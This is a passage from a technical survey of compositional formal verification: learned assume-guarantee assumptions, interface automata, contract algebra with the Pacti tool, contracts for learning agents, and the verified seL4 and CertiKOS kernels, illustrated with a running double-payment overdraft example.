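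The procedure always ends. Each automaton L* proposes has more states than the one before, so if the weakest assumption needs $n$ states, L* makes at most $n - 1$ wrong proposals. The search often stops earlier because a cruder assumption is enough to prove or disprove the property.

Cobleigh and colleagues applied the method to part of the control software for K9, an experimental NASA Mars rover, and found a violation of the property they were checking. The largest single check covered 464 states, compared with 3,630 for the two components together. But the method took 8.6 seconds, while checking both components together took 0.5 seconds.

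### Did decomposition save memory?

One small rover model is weak evidence about larger systems. Cobleigh and Avrunin, with Lori Clarke, ran a broader comparison in 2006 and published a longer version as *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008). They tested a set of systems and properties with two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA, trying every way of dividing each system into two. Then they made the systems larger by adding copies of a repeated task, such as another customer at a petrol station.

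Trying every division also takes a lot of computation, because a system of $n$ parts can be divided into two groups in $2^{n-1} - 1$ ways. A station with three customers, two pumps and an operator has 31 possible divisions.

Assume-guarantee reasoning could handle larger systems than checking the whole system at once in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. The 2006 report says this raises doubts about the usefulness of the approach. The assumptions were generated automatically, so the result doesn't show that someone who understands the system well would do as badly. It does count against the hope that splitting a system mechanically would be enough to save work.

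*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008), which Cobleigh co-wrote, summarizes the same line of work more favorably. It reports that, for most of the thirteen properties of two of the systems, learning did better than checking the whole system and produced single-state assumptions. The researchers picked some of the harder properties for their own experiments.

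They improved the method by shortening the list of actions an assumption may mention. The search starts with a few of the shared actions and adds another only when a counterexample depends on it. In the table, "size" is the number of customers, display clients ("artists") or competing users. The memory figures for learned assumptions count only the memory the model checker used.

| System | Size | Learned assumptions | Whole system |
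|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol station | 5 | 5.3 MB, 47 s | 6.3 MB, 0.8 s |
| User interface, first property | 5 | 7.8 MB, 6.6 s | 13.4 MB, 1.2 s |
| User interface, second property | 5 | Unfinished after 30 minutes | 15.7 MB, 1.5 s |
| Mars rover resource manager | 4 | 9.6 MB, 14 s | 14.3 MB, 1.5 s |
| Mars rover resource manager | 6 | 47 MB, 92 s | Out of memory at 1 GB |

Only the last row shows the result that advocates of decomposition had promised. In the other rows, learning saves at most about half the memory and takes 5 to 60 times as long, or doesn't finish. Without the shorter list of actions, the same procedure exceeded its limits in all but one case in this experiment.

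Whether decomposition saves work depends heavily on how large the assumption grows. For the rover's resource manager with three users, the learned assumption reached 501 states before the time ran out, but 8 states were enough with the shorter list of actions. Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou's *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement* replaces L* with a method that starts from a coarse abstraction of one component and refines it as needed. The resulting assumptions can be nondeterministic, and a nondeterministic automaton can be exponentially smaller than a deterministic one that allows the same traces. Filippidis's *Decomposing Formal Specifications Into Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design* (2019) instead constructs specifications for the components from a specification of the whole system, and removes variables that don't affect whether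 a component can be built.

### What an assumption costs in theory

If $A$ and $P$ are both formulas of linear temporal logic, which describes single traces, then checking $M$ under the assumption $A$ amounts to checking $A \Rightarrow P$ on $M$. The standard algorithms take time proportional to the size of $M$ but exponential in the length of the formula. Halving the size of the component therefore halves the time, but a somewhat longer assumption can more than cancel that saving, so it generally helps to keep assumptions short.

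In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Modular Model Checking* (2000), Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi studied logics that describe the whole tree of possible futures. One of these, ∀CTL, makes statements about all possible futures. Without an assumption, a checker can test a ∀CTL property in time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. With an assumption in the same logic, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, and all known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. The problem is harder still for the more expressive ∀CTL*. Checking with an 8-state assumption is far from these worst cases.

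### Assumptions about a neural network

A weakest assumption can be computed without knowing the environment, so the method works even when nobody knows how to specify the environment. Păsăreanu, Ravi Mangal, Divya Gopinath and Huafeng Yu used this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). Their case study is an aircraft that relies on a neural network to interpret camera images. The network is too large to analyse, and it has no formal specification because it learned from labelled examples. They leave the network out, model the rest of the system, and compute which sequences of network outputs keep the whole system safe.

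As a toy example, suppose a payment agent reads the balance from a scanned statement, using a network that reports either "enough" or "low", and pays 60 whenever the report is "enough". The account again starts at 100, must keep 20, and has no other transactions. A second payment would overdraw it, so the weakest assumption is that the network reports "enough" at most once.

Someone still has to discharge the assumption. Păsăreanu and her co-authors suggest using it as a run-time monitor or as a source of specifications for training and testing the network. In the toy case, the monitor would block the second payment regardless of the network's input.

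The result also depends on what the assumption can refer to. If other people can withdraw money unseen, even the first report of "enough" may come when the balance is 20, so the weakest assumption about the reports alone is that the network never reports "enough". An assumption that can also refer to the true balance is far more permissive, because it only rules out reports of "enough" when the balance is below 80. Testers who know the true balance can check this, but a monitor in the running system can't unless it has some other way to read the balance, in which case the agent wouldn't need the network.

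## Interface theories and the algebra of contracts, from 2001

A program needs a model of the finished component to compute a weakest assumption. When several companies build a system together, each often has only a description of parts the others have yet to build. In *The Algebra of Contracts*, Incer Romeo (2022) cites recent recalls of cars and aircraft as evidence that subsystems from many manufacturers are hard to integrate. Interface theories and contract theories let designers check and combine such descriptions before anyone builds the parts.

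### Interfaces that restrict the environment

*Interface theories for component-based design* (de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2001) distinguishes component models, which describe what a component does in any environment, from interface models, which describe what it requires of its environment. For a procedure that divides $x$ by $y$, the component model could be "if $y \neq 0$, the result is $x/y$", which is true whatever the caller does. The interface would be "$y \neq 0$", and a caller that might pass 0 is incompatible with it.

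De Alfaro and Henzinger's *interface automata*, also from 2001, apply this idea to the order of events. An interface automaton has states and transitions, and each transition is labelled as an input, an output or an internal action. It need not accept every input in every state, and the environment must not send an input that the current state doesn't accept. Nancy Lynch's earlier I/O automata can't express this restriction, because they accept every input in every state.

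For example, a sender accepts a message, transmits it over a network and waits. If the network answers *ack*, the sender reports *ok*. If the network answers *nack*, the sender transmits the message once more, and after another *nack* it reports *fail*. The client gives the sender a message and then accepts only *ok*.

In *Interface-based Design 3*, Henzinger checks whether the two fit together by building their *product*, an automaton whose states are pairs of a sender state and a client state. A pair is an *error state* if one component can produce an output meant for the other that the other doesn't accept at that point. Here, the error state is the pair in which the sender is about to report *fail* while the client waits for *ok*.

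Two interfaces are *compatible* if some environment can keep their product out of all error states. The test works backwards:

1. Mark the error states.
2. Mark any state from which the components can reach a marked state by an output or an internal action, since the environment can't stop them.
3. Repeat until there is nothing more to mark.
4. If the starting state is marked, the interfaces are incompatible. Otherwise delete the marked states, and the rest is the interface of the combined component.

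In the example, the network can avoid the error by not refusing twice. The combined interface therefore accepts *ack* or *nack* after the first transmission, but only *ack* after the second. Neither original interface contains this assumption, since the sender tolerates two refusals and the client does not interact with the network. Henzinger treats the test as a game that the environment wins if it can avoid the error states forever. A program can solve this game in time proportional to the size of the product.

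The test would also have caught the overdraft. Suppose the account's interface accepts *pay* when the balance is 100 but not when it is 40, and the agent's interface outputs *pay* twice. The agent's first payment takes the pair into an error state, and no environment can prevent that payment. The designer therefore learns before any money moves that the interfaces are incompatible.

This notion of compatibility is optimistic. *Modal Interface Automata* (2013) describes a pessimistic alternative, which rejects a pair of interfaces if any environment could trigger an error. The optimistic rule makes sense during design, when someone can still choose a network that never refuses twice. Nobody can guarantee that of the public internet, so the sender and client shouldn't be deployed together on it. The two rules agree on a closed system, which has no outside inputs and can reach any remaining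 error by itself.

### Parts from different suppliers

Interface automata have two properties that matter when different parties build the components. De Alfaro and Henzinger (2005), in *Interface-based design*, call them *incremental design* and *independent implementability*. Incremental design means that designers can check some of the interfaces for compatibility before they know the rest. Independent implementability means that different people can refine compatible interfaces separately, and the results will still be compatible. If $g$ and $g'$ are compatible, $f$ refines $g$, and $f'$ refines $g'$, then $f$ and $f'$ are compatible, and the combination of $f$ and $f'$ refines the combination of $g$ and $g'$.

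For this to work, a refinement must accept every input the original accepts and produce only outputs the original could produce. Suppose an interface accepts even numbers and returns whole numbers. A part that accepts every whole number and returns only odd ones refines it. A part that accepts only multiples of four doesn't, because a caller that keeps to the original interface might pass 6.

A company can therefore write the interfaces, check once that they are compatible, and give each to a different supplier. No supplier has to see another's work, and the company doesn't have to repeat the check when the parts arrive. By contrast, Owicki and Gries's method requires the text of every program to check for interference. But compatibility is a modest guarantee, because a part that accepts every message and never answers also refines its interface.

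Checking connections one at a time can also lose information. In an example from Henzinger's *Interface-based Design 2*, a component has inputs $x$ and $y$ and an output $z$ that can take any value. It assumes that if $x = 0$, then $y = 0$. If a designer first connects $z$ to $x$, then $x$ might be 0, so the new interface has to assume $y = 0$. Connecting $z$ to $y$ is then impossible, because $z$ might not be 0. But connecting $z$ to both inputs in a single step works, because $x$ and $y$ are then always equal.

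### Contracts as pairs of sets

An interface automaton combines assumptions and guarantees in one description. The contract theory that Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues set out in *Contracts for System Design*, published in 2018, keeps them apart. A *behaviour* gives values to all the variables in the system, at one moment or over a whole run. A component $M$ is the set of behaviours it allows, and connecting two components means taking the intersection of their sets. A contract is a pair $(A, G)$ of such sets. The component $M$ *implements* the contract if

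$$M \cap A \subseteq G$$

or in words, if every behaviour of $M$ that satisfies the assumption also satisfies the guarantee. This is the same as $M \subseteq G \cup \neg A$, where $\neg A$ is the set of behaviours outside $A$. *Saturating* a contract means replacing $G$ with $G \cup \neg A$, which doesn't change which components implement it.

One contract *refines* another if its assumption is weaker or equal and its guarantee, after saturation, is stronger or equal. For example, suppose two contracts both assume $x \le 10$, and the first guarantees $y \le 2x$ while the second guarantees $y \le 20$. Without saturation, the first guarantee doesn't imply the second, since $x$ could be 15 and $y$ could be 30. With saturation, it does, because both guarantees then apply only where $x \le 10$.

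Now connect an implementation of $(A_1, G_1)$ to an implementation of $(A_2, G_2)$, with both contracts saturated. Both guarantees hold, so the combined guarantee is $G_1 \cap G_2$. The environment $E$ has to ensure that each component's assumption holds, and it can count on the other component's guarantee:

$$E \cap G_2 \subseteq A_1 \qquad\qquad E \cap G_1 \subseteq A_2$$

The largest $E$ that meets both conditions is the combined assumption, which simplifies to

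$$A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \neg(G_1 \cap G_2)$$

The environment doesn't have to rule out the behaviours in $\neg(G_1 \cap G_2)$, because the two components already do. This term lets one component's guarantee discharge the other's assumption.

The formula doesn't let an assumption discharge itself. After saturation, the guarantees of Maier's two unrestricted components exclude nothing, so the combined contract still assumes that the balance never falls below 20. The formula is too cautious for Abadi and Lamport's two processes that copy each other's variable, because it yields only that if either variable stays at 0, both do. Proving that both stay at 0 requires the argument about the first bad step, which plain implication between sets of whole traces doesn't include.

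### A composition in numbers

Let component $F$ assume $x \le 10$ and guarantee $y \le 2x$. Let component $H$, which takes $y$ as its input, assume $y \le 15$ and guarantee $z \le y + 5$.

The combined guarantee follows by substitution. Since $y \le 2x$, we have $z \le y + 5 \le 2x + 5$.

For the assumption, it would not help to ask the environment for both $x \le 10$ and $y \le 15$, because the environment doesn't control $y$. It controls $x$, and $F$ may produce any $y$ up to $2x$. All of these values satisfy $H$'s assumption exactly when $2x \le 15$, so the environment must keep $x$ at or below 7.5. This also satisfies $x \le 10$. The combined contract is

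$$\big(x \le 7.5,\quad z \le 2x + 5\big)$$

With $x = 7$, $y$ is at most 14 and $z$ at most 19. With $x = 9$, $F$'s contract allows $y = 18$, for which $H$ guarantees nothing. The real $F$ might never produce more than $x$, in which case 9 would be harmless, but its contract doesn't guarantee that.

The same calculation gives Dijkstra's figure of 140 for two payments of 60 that each assume a balance of at least 80 and guarantee to take no more than 60.

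### Several viewpoints and missing parts

Designers need operations besides composition. One team may write a contract for what a component computes while another writes one for its power consumption, and the component has to implement both. *Conjunction* gives the loosest contract that refines both. An environment that satisfies either assumption is valid, and the component must then provide the guarantee that goes with that assumption. *Merging* applies when both assumptions should hold together.

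The *quotient* gives the contract of a missing part. Given a contract $(A, G)$ for the whole system and a contract $(A_1, G_1)$ for a part that already exists, it is the loosest contract for the rest that makes the whole system work. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, collect the formulas. For saturated contracts they simplify to:

| Operation | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
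| Composition | $(A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \neg(G_1 \cap G_2)$ | $G_1 \cap G_2$ |
| Conjunction | $A_1 \cup A_2$ | $G_1 \cap G_2$ |
| Merging | $A_1 \cap A_2$ | $(G_1 \cap G_2) \cup \neg(A_1 \cap A_2)$ |
| Quotient | $A \cap G_1$ | $(G \cap A_1) \cup \neg(A \cap G_1)$ |

Suppose a customer wants a system that guarantees $z \le 2x + 5$ whenever $x \le 6$, and the designer already has $F$. The missing part receives $y$, which is at most $2x$ and therefore at most 12. To guarantee $z \le 2x + 5$ without knowing $x$, it has to ensure $z \le y + 5$. The quotient is therefore $(y \le 12,\ z \le y + 5)$. Component $H$ refines this contract, because it accepts $y$ up to 15 and gives the same guarantee, so the designer can reuse $H$ as the missing part.

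The quotient is the loosest possible contract for the missing part, so it gives the supplier as much freedom as possible. According to *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, industry generally uses rules of thumb to specify the missing part.

The quotient is also useful for parts that nobody knows how to specify, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Incer and colleagues start from a contract for a whole car and a contract for its controller, and compute what the detector has to achieve. In their model, the distance $d$ to the crosswalk is between 1 and 10. The car has to satisfy its safety property for pedestrians with probability at least $0.99(1 - 0.1d)$, and the controller achieves at least $1.58\,r - 0.622$, where $r$ is the share of pedestrians the detector recognises. Solving for $r$ gives

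$$r \ \ge\ 1.02 - 0.063\,d$$

with a minimum of 0.6, because the controller's contract assumes at least that. The detector must recognise about 96% of pedestrians at distance 1 and about 70% at distance 5. Someone can then test a detector against these figures. The result depends on a controller bound that Incer and colleagues fitted to a sampled range of detection rates. It also treats the probabilities as ordinary numbers in an inequality, whereas in probabilistic contracts the guarantee itself may fail with some probability.

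### What the tools compute

Writing a contract is often easier than calculating with one, because the formulas make each result longer than the contracts it came from. The formula for connecting $F$ to $H$, for instance, gives an assumption that mentions $x$, $y$ and $z$. Pacti, an open-source Python package, reduces such results to short lists of conditions. Its contracts have four elements:

- a set of input variables;
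- a set of output variables;
- assumptions that mention only inputs;
- guarantees that mention only inputs and outputs.

When Pacti composes $F$ with $H$, it eliminates $y$ and returns the contract with 7.5. It may return a slightly looser contract than the exact composition, which is sound because any system that meets the exact contract also meets the looser one. For a quotient, it may return a stricter contract than necessary, which is sound for the same reason.

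*Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) describes Pacti as supporting linear inequalities and being extensible to other kinds of constraint. Linear inequalities cannot express a requirement such as $b \ge 20 + an$ if both the payment amount $a$ and the number of payments $n$ can vary. Incer and colleagues also used Pacti to find safe moves for five robots on a grid, merging the robots' contracts at every time step. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) builds on Pacti to locate faults.

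Pacti avoids circular reasoning by rejecting the composition of two components that feed each other if their assumptions depend on the values they exchange. The order of composition can also matter. After composing $F$ with $H$, Pacti drops $y$ from the interface, so a third component that needs $y$ can no longer receive it. In 2023, Incer and colleagues planned to let users choose which outputs to keep.

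All of these operations calculate with contracts and don't establish whether the real parts implement them. One obstacle to checking this by experiment, according to *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023), is that nobody has yet found a sound way to extend the well-developed methods for testing ordinary properties to contracts.

### Contracts for secrecy

McLean pointed out that removing traces from a system can break secrecy. An ordinary contract applies to each behaviour separately, so a system that satisfies it still does after traces are removed. An ordinary contract therefore can't express noninterference.

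*Hypercontracts* (2021) generalises the theory by replacing sets of behaviours with sets of components. If a component is a set of traces, then a requirement is a set of sets of traces. A hypercontract specifies which environments and which complete systems are acceptable. Ordinary assume-guarantee contracts are a special case, and the paper's main illustration is a contract for information flow. Expressing secrecy as a contract doesn't stop McCullough's two systems from leaking when they are connected, so the composed contract has to account for the leak, for example by accepting fewer environments.

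### Teams of learning agents

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) adapts the framework to agents with different abilities that learn by trial and error. In its example, a knight, a king and a rook press coloured plates in a maze to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. An automaton describes the team's task as a sequence of events, such as pressing the yellow plate, and allows some choice of route.

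A contract covers one or more of these events and sets a time limit and a required probability of success for each. It also includes a rule for choosing the next event and an automaton that tracks progress. An agent's learned policy has to reach the required probability from every state in which the preceding events could have left the maze. That set of states plays the role of Hoare's intermediate assertion.

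Klukas and Neary prove that if two components satisfy their contracts, their composition satisfies the combined contract. The proof is immediate because every requirement concerns a single event. The framework avoids most of the difficulty by assuming that the team attempts only one event at a time and that uninvolved agents stay idle and don't interfere. The assignment of agents to events also has to be feasible as a whole. If the team has to hold down the yellow and blue plates at the same time, the knight can't be responsible for both, and this isn't evident from either contract alone.

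Their algorithm alternates between assigning events to agents, training the agents and measuring the results. In the maze, the king's estimated success rate after about 940,000 training steps was 1% for the first yellow plate and 55% for reaching the throne. The algorithm switched the team to another route and later gave two of the king's events to the knight. On three other tasks, with five training runs each, the method reached 100% success in the final tests. Competing methods took 7 to 11 times as long in a small timing experiment, but Klukas and Neary caution that the difference in time also reflects a different learning algorithm.

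The contracts require a success rate from the worst starting state, but Klukas and Neary estimated it from 128 test runs with sampled starting states. They acknowledge that the estimates are not certified bounds. Even if all 128 runs succeeded, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the average success rate is above about 97.7%, and the rate from an unusually bad starting state could be much lower.

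### Shared names and complete interfaces

Intersecting two contracts' sets makes sense only if both contracts use the same variables with the same meaning. Suppose an account holds 100, with a payment of 60 pending. One supplier's component guarantees $b \ge 80$, where $b$ is the booked balance, 100. Another supplier's component assumes $b \ge 80$, where $b$ is the balance after pending payments, 40. The guarantee formally discharges the assumption because the two formulas are identical, but the assumption is false. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, fix a vocabulary of checkable statements about tool calls before they write contracts on an agent's whole sequence of actions.

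An interface also has to include everything through which one component can affect another. Pacti doesn't allow two components to output the same variable, but every payment changes the same balance. A designer therefore has to write $b_0$ for the balance before any payment, $b_1$ after the first and $b_2$ after the second, which fixes the order of the payments in advance.

The gatekeeper's mistake with the two payments of 60 amounts to giving both payments the input $b_0$:

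$$\big(b_0 \ge 80,\ b_1 \ge b_0 - 60\big) \qquad\qquad \big(b_0 \ge 80,\ b_2 \ge b_0 - 60\big)$$

Their composition assumes $b_0 \ge 80$ and guarantees that $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both at least 20. The calculation is correct, but neither variable is the balance after both payments.

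## Linking verified software layers, from 2009

The contracts for the two payments describe a payment as a step that takes 60 from a balance. On a real computer, a payment is code in a language such as C, which a compiler translates into machine instructions. These run under an operating-system kernel, the part of the system with unrestricted access to the hardware. A proof about the code assumes that the compiler preserves its meaning and that the kernel stops other programs from overwriting the balance. Researchers have proved both kinds of statement about working compilers and kernels. Combining these proofs into one requires each layer to guarantee what the layer above assumes, in the same terms.

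### A kernel that refines its specification

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, verified a *microkernel*, which leaves as much as possible, including device drivers, to ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, relates three descriptions of the kernel:

- The *abstract specification* describes what each operation does. Its scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run.
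- The *executable specification* describes how. Its scheduler searches a set of queues in order of priority.
- The C code does the same with arrays and pointers.

To show that a lower description refines a higher one, the prover chooses a relation $R$ between their states, such as "this linked list in memory holds the programs in that queue". If $\sigma$ is a state of the higher description and $s$ a state of the lower one, every step of the lower one must have a counterpart:

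$$R(\sigma, s)\ \wedge\ s \to s' \ \Rightarrow\ \exists \sigma':\ \sigma \to \sigma'\ \wedge\ R(\sigma', s')$$

By induction, every run of the lower description then matches a run of the higher one. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. The two theorems can be combined because the executable specification appears in both, much as Hoare's intermediate assertion appears in two triples.

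Any Hoare triple that is true of the abstract specification is then true of the C code. But a refinement may drop behaviours, and McLean pointed out that this can break secrecy.

The model allows user programs to do anything, so the theorem also covers malicious ones. The kernel never crashes and every request to it eventually returns, as long as the proof's assumptions about the compiler and the hardware hold.

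The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4, and is 200,000 lines long. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants that every kernel operation has to preserve. The effort needed to verify a change is therefore hard to predict from its size. One new operation, which combined several existing ones, took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Introducing single-use permissions to reply to a message affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke invariants throughout the kernel and took about a person-year to re-verify.

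Interrupts complicate the assertions between steps. If an interrupt can arrive between steps $A$ and $B$, then $A$ must establish the preconditions of every possible interrupt handler, and every handler must leave $B$'s preconditions true. The seL4 kernel runs mostly with interrupts off and checks for them at a few chosen points. If it finds one, it leaves the current operation, handles the interrupt and restarts the operation, which establishes the operation's preconditions again.

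### What the proof takes for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems apply. The Foundation oversees the kernel's development.

| Assumption | Current status |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker translate the C code correctly | Discharged on some architectures |
| The hand-written assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on Arm) | Assumed |
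| The hardware behaves as the model predicts | Assumed |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Assumed |
| The boot code leaves the kernel in a correct starting state (about 1,200 lines) | Assumed |
| Devices that write directly to memory do not misbehave | Assumed, unless someone verifies their drivers |
| No secrets leak through channels missing from the model, such as timing | Needed only for the confidentiality proof |

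Heiser (2026), one of seL4's designers, describes how the first assumption was discharged. A separate set of tools proves that the compiled kernel has the same meaning that the correctness proof gives to the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But each of these proofs covers one compiled kernel and doesn't show that the same compiler will translate the payment program correctly.

The assumption about devices makes the kernel depend on programs above it. A network card with *direct memory access* can write to memory without going through the processor's protection, so a faulty driver could make it overwrite the kernel. The driver's proof would probably rely on the kernel. This circular reasoning can be sound for safety properties if neither side can be the first to break its guarantee. But someone has to verify the driver, and that proof isn't part of seL4.

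### What a verified kernel guarantees to the programs above it

In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that installing seL4 does not make a system verified. A downloaded copy may use a configuration that nobody has verified. Even with a verified configuration, the system builder has to set up the isolation correctly and verify the critical components.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes three security theorems, which are available for some configurations:

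- *Integrity*: a program cannot change data without permission.
- *Availability*: a program cannot interfere with another's use of resources without permission.
- *Confidentiality*: a program cannot learn another's information without permission.

The integrity theorem assumes that the builder has not given components that should be isolated write access to each other. The confidentiality theorem applies only between scheduling *domains*, which are groups of programs that the kernel runs in separate time slots. The theorem does not cover programs within the same domain. For some configurations, a verified program can read a description of the intended permissions and set up the system accordingly at startup.

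Suppose a payment program stores the account balance in its own memory, and an AI agent runs as a separate program that can only send requests to it. If the builder gives no other program write access to that memory, the integrity theorem ensures that the agent can't change the balance directly. In Jones's terms, the kernel satisfies the rely-condition that no other program changes the balance. The builder can then verify the payment program alone, however large or untrustworthy the agent is. A report by NICTA, the Australian research centre where seL4 began, proposed this approach for systems with millions of lines of code, to focus most of the proof effort on a few trusted components.

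But the kernel's specification doesn't define payments. If the payment program checks both requests for 60 against the same balance reading of 100 and then writes −20 to its own memory, the kernel permits the write, and the write violates no theorem about seL4.

### A compiler proved correct for whole programs

The payment program also needs a compiler. Xavier Leroy's CompCert, which dates from 2005, is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that every behaviour of the compiled program is one the source program allows, provided the source program never does anything undefined, such as reading through an invalid pointer. The programmer has to discharge this assumption.

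The original theorem covered only complete programs. *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers* (Gu, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) explains why it doesn't extend directly to a separately compiled part. When a program starts, its memory contains only global variables, which are the same in the source and compiled versions. The two memories diverge as functions start and finish, because CompCert's model of C gives each local variable its own block, whereas the compiled code may merge several blocks into one or keep a variable in a register. A function called in the middle of a run therefore starts with memory that already differs between the two versions.

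The end of the run raises a similar problem. For a complete program, only its inputs, outputs and final result matter, so the proof can ignore what remains in memory. But when a function returns, its caller goes on using that memory, so a theorem about a separately compiled function has to cover what the function leaves there.

CompCertX, Gu and colleagues' modified version of CompCert, has a theorem about each compiled function. The theorem allows the caller to be any assembly code and describes how the memory after the compiled function runs corresponds to the memory in the source model. CompCertX restricts the source language, however. A function in one layer can't update local variables that belong to another layer, though many C programs do this. Gu and colleagues therefore don't regard CompCertX as a full separate compiler for C. In 2016 CompCert's developers extended its main theorem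 to C files that are compiled separately with the same compiler and then linked, but the extended theorem still doesn't cover hand-written assembly code.

Compiling seL4 with CompCert would not have been enough to remove the seL4 proof's assumption that the compiler is correct. The two proofs would also have to give C the same meaning, and Klein and colleagues' model of C includes assumptions about GCC that go beyond the C standard.

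### Layers and deep specifications

Gu and colleagues at Yale used CompCertX to build versions of the CertiKOS kernel. They split the kernel into *layers*, each using only the operations of the layer below. A *layer interface* $L$ consists of an abstract state and a set of operations on it. A *certified layer* is a triple $(L_1, M, L_2)$ with a proof that the code $M$, using the operations of $L_1$, implements those of $L_2$.

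The kernel's memory allocator is a small example. The kernel stores a table in a C array with 1,048,576 entries, one for each page of memory. The first layer adds two operations, which read and write an entry. Its interface replaces the array with a mathematical table, and programs above that layer lose permission to access the array directly. The second layer adds an operation that searches for a free page. It is specified to mark the first free page as taken and return its number, or to change nothing and report failure if no page is free. The proof of the search code refers only to the mathematical table, because the first layer already handles the array.

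Gu and colleagues require specifications to be *deep*, which means that any two implementations of the same specification behave identically in every program that uses them. Partial correctness is too weak to guarantee this. A procedure that computes factorials and one that runs forever can satisfy the same partial-correctness triple, so a caller can't use the triple to prove that its own program finishes. The kernel's specifications are deterministic, so they fix the result of every operation.

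The payment contract $\{b \ge 80\}\ \mathit{pay}\ \{b \ge 20\}$ isn't deep either, because it doesn't determine the final balance. A deep version could specify that a payment from a balance of at least 80 reduces it by exactly 60, and that any other payment is an error.

### Vertical and horizontal composition

Write $P@L$ for the program $P$ running on a machine that provides the operations of $L$, and $P \oplus M$ for $P$ linked with the code $M$. The theorem about a certified layer is a *contextual refinement*:

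$$\forall P:\quad (P \oplus M)@L_1 \ \sqsubseteq\ P@L_2$$

This means that any program $P$ using the layer, when run with the real code below, behaves only in ways it could with the abstract operations. The theorem applies only if $P$ runs without errors on $L_2$. With the deep payment specification, a program that pays 60 twice from a balance of 100 reaches an error on the second payment, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its author can find this out by examining $P$ and $L_2$, without looking at $M$.

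The simulation behind this theorem runs in the opposite direction from seL4's. Gu and colleagues show that the code can match every step of the specification, which is easier to prove than the reverse. In general, such a proof doesn't rule out other behavior by the code, but this machine is deterministic, so the run that matches the specification is the only one.

The rule for *vertical composition* stacks one layer on another:

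$$\frac{L_1 \vdash_R M : L_2 \qquad L_2 \vdash_S N : L_3}{L_1 \vdash_{R \circ S} M \oplus N : L_3}$$

Here $L_1 \vdash_R M : L_2$ means that $M$ implements $L_2$ on top of $L_1$, with $R$ relating the states of the two. The corresponding result for whole programs follows in two steps, because $P \oplus N$ is itself a program that uses $L_2$:

$$(P \oplus N \oplus M)@L_1 \ \sqsubseteq\ (P \oplus N)@L_2 \ \sqsubseteq\ P@L_3$$

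Canetti's composition theorem for protocols works in a similar way, by treating the larger protocol as part of the environment.

*Horizontal composition* combines two pieces of code that use the same layer:

$$\frac{L \vdash_R M : L_1 \qquad L \vdash_R N : L_2}{L \vdash_R M \oplus N : L_1 \oplus L_2}$$

Both premises must use the same relation $R$, so both pieces of code must view the state in the same way. Otherwise, each could keep its own invariant about the same memory and break the other's. The spending credits have this problem if one module issues them and another collects bank fees from the same balance without consuming any credits.

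The layer rules don't allow this combination, and there are two ways to repair it. The fee module can go above the credit module and use its operations, so that every fee consumes a credit. Or it can go below, and then the credit module's interface has to change to allow for fees.

### How much work the layers saved

The most realistic of the 2015 kernels has 37 layers and about 3,000 lines of C and assembly code, and it can run Linux as a guest. Gu and colleagues estimate the effort at less than one person-year. Their breakdown adds up to 11 person-months, plus 2 for linking the code and extracting it from the proof assistant.

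Comparing CertiKOS with seL4's 11 person-years exaggerates the difference in effort, because Klein and colleagues had to develop much of their method as they went. They estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years. At that rate, the 7,500 verified lines of C counted by Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, come to 1,250 lines per person-year, against nearly 2,800 for CertiKOS. The kernels also differ in size and features, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining twofold difference comes from the layers.

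The time it took to change the kernel is better evidence. Gu and colleagues added support for guest operating systems by inserting nine layers into the existing kernel, which took 1.5 person-months. To make a small version for embedded devices, they removed the top 12 layers and some features from lower layers, which took half a person-month. The operations left at the top needed no new specifications, because the old ones already described their full behaviour.

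The 2015 proofs stacked the layers using the whole-program result directly, because the code predated the rules. They did not cover about 470 lines of code, the device drivers, or the assembler that turns CompCert's output into machine code.

Gu, Shao and colleagues (2016), in *CertiKOS*, extended the approach to a kernel that runs programs concurrently on several processors. Each operation behaves like its specification in any surrounding program and under any valid interleaving, with rely-conditions limiting what the other processors may do. The kernel took about two person-years and, according to the talk *CertiKOS* (2017), has 6,500 lines of C and assembly code. The group's 2018 toolkit for concurrent layers also preserves progress guarantees, so that a sleeping program doesn't wait forever. This liveness property depends on other programs to wake the sleeper.

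### Specifications with proofs on both sides

CertiKOS influenced a larger American project called DeepSpec. According to NSF (2015), the US science agency that funded it, the project aimed to connect compilers, operating systems, program analysis tools and processor designs at their specifications. Its researchers asked for specifications with four features:

- *Rich*: the specification describes the component's behaviour in detail.
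- *Two-sided*: it is connected both to an implementation and to programs that use the component.
- *Formal*: it is written in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning.
- *Live*: machine-checked proofs connect it to the actual code, so a change to the code that violates it also breaks a proof.

The payment certificate lacked the second feature because nobody had tried to verify a program that used it. The first attempt would have exposed its weak postcondition. Two-sided specifications take more work, though, and a single verified client shows only that the specification is strong enough for that client.

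### Where verified systems failed

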